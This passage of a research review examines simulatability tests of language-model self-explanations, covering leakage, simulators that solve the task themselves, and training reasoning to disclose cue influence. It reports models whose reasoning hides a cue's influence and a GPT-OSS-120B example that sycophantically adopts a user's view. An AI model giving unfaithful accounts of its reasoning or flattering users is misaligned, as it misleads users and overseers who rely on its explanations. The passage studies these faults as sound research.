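The comparison also favored the target model, because the other model was explaining its own answer rather than the target's and had not seen the target's answers to other questions. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. To show such self-knowledge, they would need to give the other model many of the target's answers, ask it to describe the pattern, and compare the best such description with the target's explanation.

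Access to a private chain of thought can't be the whole cause of the advantage. The Gemma models don't write one, and GPT-5.2 had an 8.9-point advantage even with its reasoning turned off. In some cases, though, the model wrote the explanation before the answer, so the explanation could have influenced the answer.

The paper also describes its choice of simulators inconsistently. According to the main text, the simulators came from outside the families of both the target and the model that wrote the explanation, but the formula in the appendix excludes only the explaining model's family. If the researchers followed the formula, the two conditions used different mixes of simulators, whose accuracy with explanations ranged from 77 to 84%. This could have affected the result, since the advantage was about one point of accuracy.

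The evidence for self-knowledge in this sense is therefore weak, but there is better evidence that models' explanations differ in ways that match their behaviour, since the difference has the same sign in all five families.

### Simulators that solve the task

A language model used as a simulator may know how to do the task itself, and may then answer the question instead of predicting the target model's answer. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this on six text-classification datasets, including film reviews, news stories and short biographies. The target models were classifiers, and the simulators were four language models, each with at most 15 billion parameters, that did not reason before answering.

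In the full version of the test, the simulator sees 20 texts with the target's predictions and an explanation. It then predicts the target's labels for 20 new texts, without explanations. The explanations are lists of influential words, written justifications, or "concepts", which are groups of related words that stand for patterns in the target's activations. In the most basic version, the simulator sees only a description of the task and the names of the classes.

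The researchers chose the texts so that the target was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore agree with the target 50% of the time. But even with only the class names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Their score is

agreement = ½ × (agreement when the target is right) + ½ × (agreement when the target is wrong)

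The first half contributes at most 0.5, so a simulator that scores 0.7 must get at least 0.2 from the second half by matching at least 40% of the target's errors. If it matches only 90% of the correct outputs, it must match 50% of the errors.

Shared errors are usually stronger evidence than shared correct answers, but they can arise without any information about the particular target model. These simulators hadn't seen any of the target's predictions. Language models probably make mistakes on many of the same texts, and some of the "errors" may be sensible answers to texts that the dataset labels wrongly.

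On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the simulators clearly labeled the reviews themselves instead of predicting the target model's answers. With only the class names, all four agreed with the correct labels more than 90% of the time. Across all versions of the prompt, they agreed with the target model only 45 to 53% of the time, as expected if they ignored its errors.

Adding explanations changed little. For three simulators, concepts typically raised the score by one to three points, and written justifications gave no reliable improvement. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, most kinds of explanation lowered the score. The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods had the same average score of 0.712, although one described the concept for dentists with terms such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and the other gave terms such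 as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the dentist class.

Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, even when the simulator disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most on a dataset with easily confused emotions such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators had more trouble doing the task themselves. Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators mainly rely on what they already know about the task. They acknowledge that their results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations, and that larger simulators or ones that reason might behave differently.

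### A key to hidden class names

If a test hides the class names to fix this problem, an explanation can get a high score just by revealing them. An earlier version of the test replaced "surgeon" with a label such as "Class_0", so a simulator had to learn what each label meant from the examples and explanations.

Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately empty explanation that gave the class name as its only concept. When the class names were visible, the explanation amounted to saying that the model predicted "surgeon" because of the concept "surgeon", and it was only 0.002 better than no explanation. When the names were hidden, the explanation linked "Class_0" to "surgeon", so the simulator could go back to doing the task itself. In that condition, the empty explanation was 0.022 better than the best real method and 0.138 better than no explanation.

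This is leakage again, as when a mask reveals an image's class through the positions of the missing pixels. Hase and colleagues' correction doesn't apply directly, because it checks whether an explanation reveals the answer to the same question, and here the simulator gets no explanations for the texts it has to label. Hiding the class names in the explanations wouldn't be enough, because "scalpel" and "operating theatre" would also reveal "surgeon". Poché and colleagues recommend including the empty explanation as a baseline. If a method can't beat this baseline, there is no evidence that its explanations convey anything about the target beyond what the labels mean.

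### Which objections apply to the normalized gain

Mayne and colleagues' design avoids several of these problems. It subtracts the simulator's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it, which removes the success that comes from doing the task unaided. If simulators ignored the explanations, the measured gain would be too small. Simulators would predict these target models poorly by giving the correct answer, because the targets were right only 39 to 67% of the time on average across the six datasets with known answers. An explanation can't help by revealing a label, because the simulator sees the class names and the target's first answer in both conditions.

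The design is more vulnerable to a related objection, that an explanation can help the simulator do the task itself. For example, an explanation of how age and chest pain affect the risk of heart disease gives the simulator medical information that would help it predict any competent model. This is consistent with the findings that another model's explanation gives most of the gain and that stronger simulators gain less. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a simulator from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of 23%. The comparison is rough because Gemini made far fewer predictions.

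The dollar bill problem remains in a milder form. Predicting the target's answer for a record that differs in at most two features requires less outside knowledge than predicting its answer about a new object. But if the explanation doesn't mention a feature that changed, the simulator still has to guess how that feature affects the target's answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and its explanation emphasized her job as an executive. It predicted the opposite for a divorced black woman with the same job. The first explanation didn't mention race or marital status, so it gave the simulator no information about how they would affect Claude's prediction.

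For these reasons, the normalized gain is good evidence that explanations help predict a model's behavior, but weaker evidence that they describe how the model reached its answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, with people as well as language models predicting before and after seeing the explanation. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

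### Training models to help a simulator

If a simulator's accuracy measures how informative an explanation is, developers can also train models to write explanations that increase that accuracy. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020 and penalized explanations that leaked the answer. With their more stable training method, leakage fell from 86% to 75% in one case, but only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant.

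Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had more success with much larger models. They trained models on two kinds of question pair. In the first kind, one question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the other is the same question without the cue. The simulator reads the model's reasoning about the question with the cue and predicts its answer to the one without. The reasoning helps the simulator only if it mentions the cue's influence when there is one and doesn't claim an influence when there isn't.

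In the second kind, a language model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. Hase and Potts kept only pairs on which the simulator and the target model disagreed about the right answer. A simulator that just answered the question itself would therefore tend to mispredict the target model's answer, which deals with the main problem Poché and colleagues identified.

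When the reasoning leads the simulator to a wrong prediction, the target model rewrites the reasoning until the prediction is correct, for up to ten attempts. Training then makes successful reasoning more likely and unsuccessful reasoning less likely. Rewriting fails more often for the related questions, so Hase and Potts also sampled 16 chains of thought per question to find more good examples.

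They scored the cue tests with the G-mean, which penalizes both missed influences and false alarms:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A simulator that never reported an influence would have a G-mean of zero, however rare the influences were. Training GPT-OSS-120B raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On SNLI, the simulator detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. A simulator that saw only the answers didn't improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. Training also worked better than telling the models how the test worked or asking them for more thorough explanations.

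In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she thought it wasn't. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with her both before and after training. Before training, it treated the matter as minor in its reasoning and didn't mention that her opinion had affected the answer. After training, it first argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". The training rewards models for disclosing a cue's influence, but not for resisting it.

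The improvement carried over to other datasets and to cues that the models hadn't seen in training, but mostly not to cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment that marks one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. This suggests that the model learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than influences in general.

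The simulator's accuracy on the related questions rose only slightly, by about two points. The reasoning itself was responsible for the gain on only two of the four datasets, where the advantage of reading the reasoning over seeing only the answer grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on a set of questions about justice. On the other two, about everyday ethics and law, the simulator improved because the model's answers became more consistent and so easier to predict without the reasoning. There was no improvement on MMLU. Hase and Potts suggest that the method suits tasks that apply general principles better than tasks that test separate facts. The hummingbird example illustrates why, since a simulator cannot infer from an explanation of one fact what the model believes about another.

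Training on one kind of pair didn't help with the other, so a model that had learned to admit the influence of a professor's opinion was no easier to predict on related questions. Training also made the models less accurate, usually by one or two points, though Hase and Potts expect that rewarding correct answers during training would prevent this.
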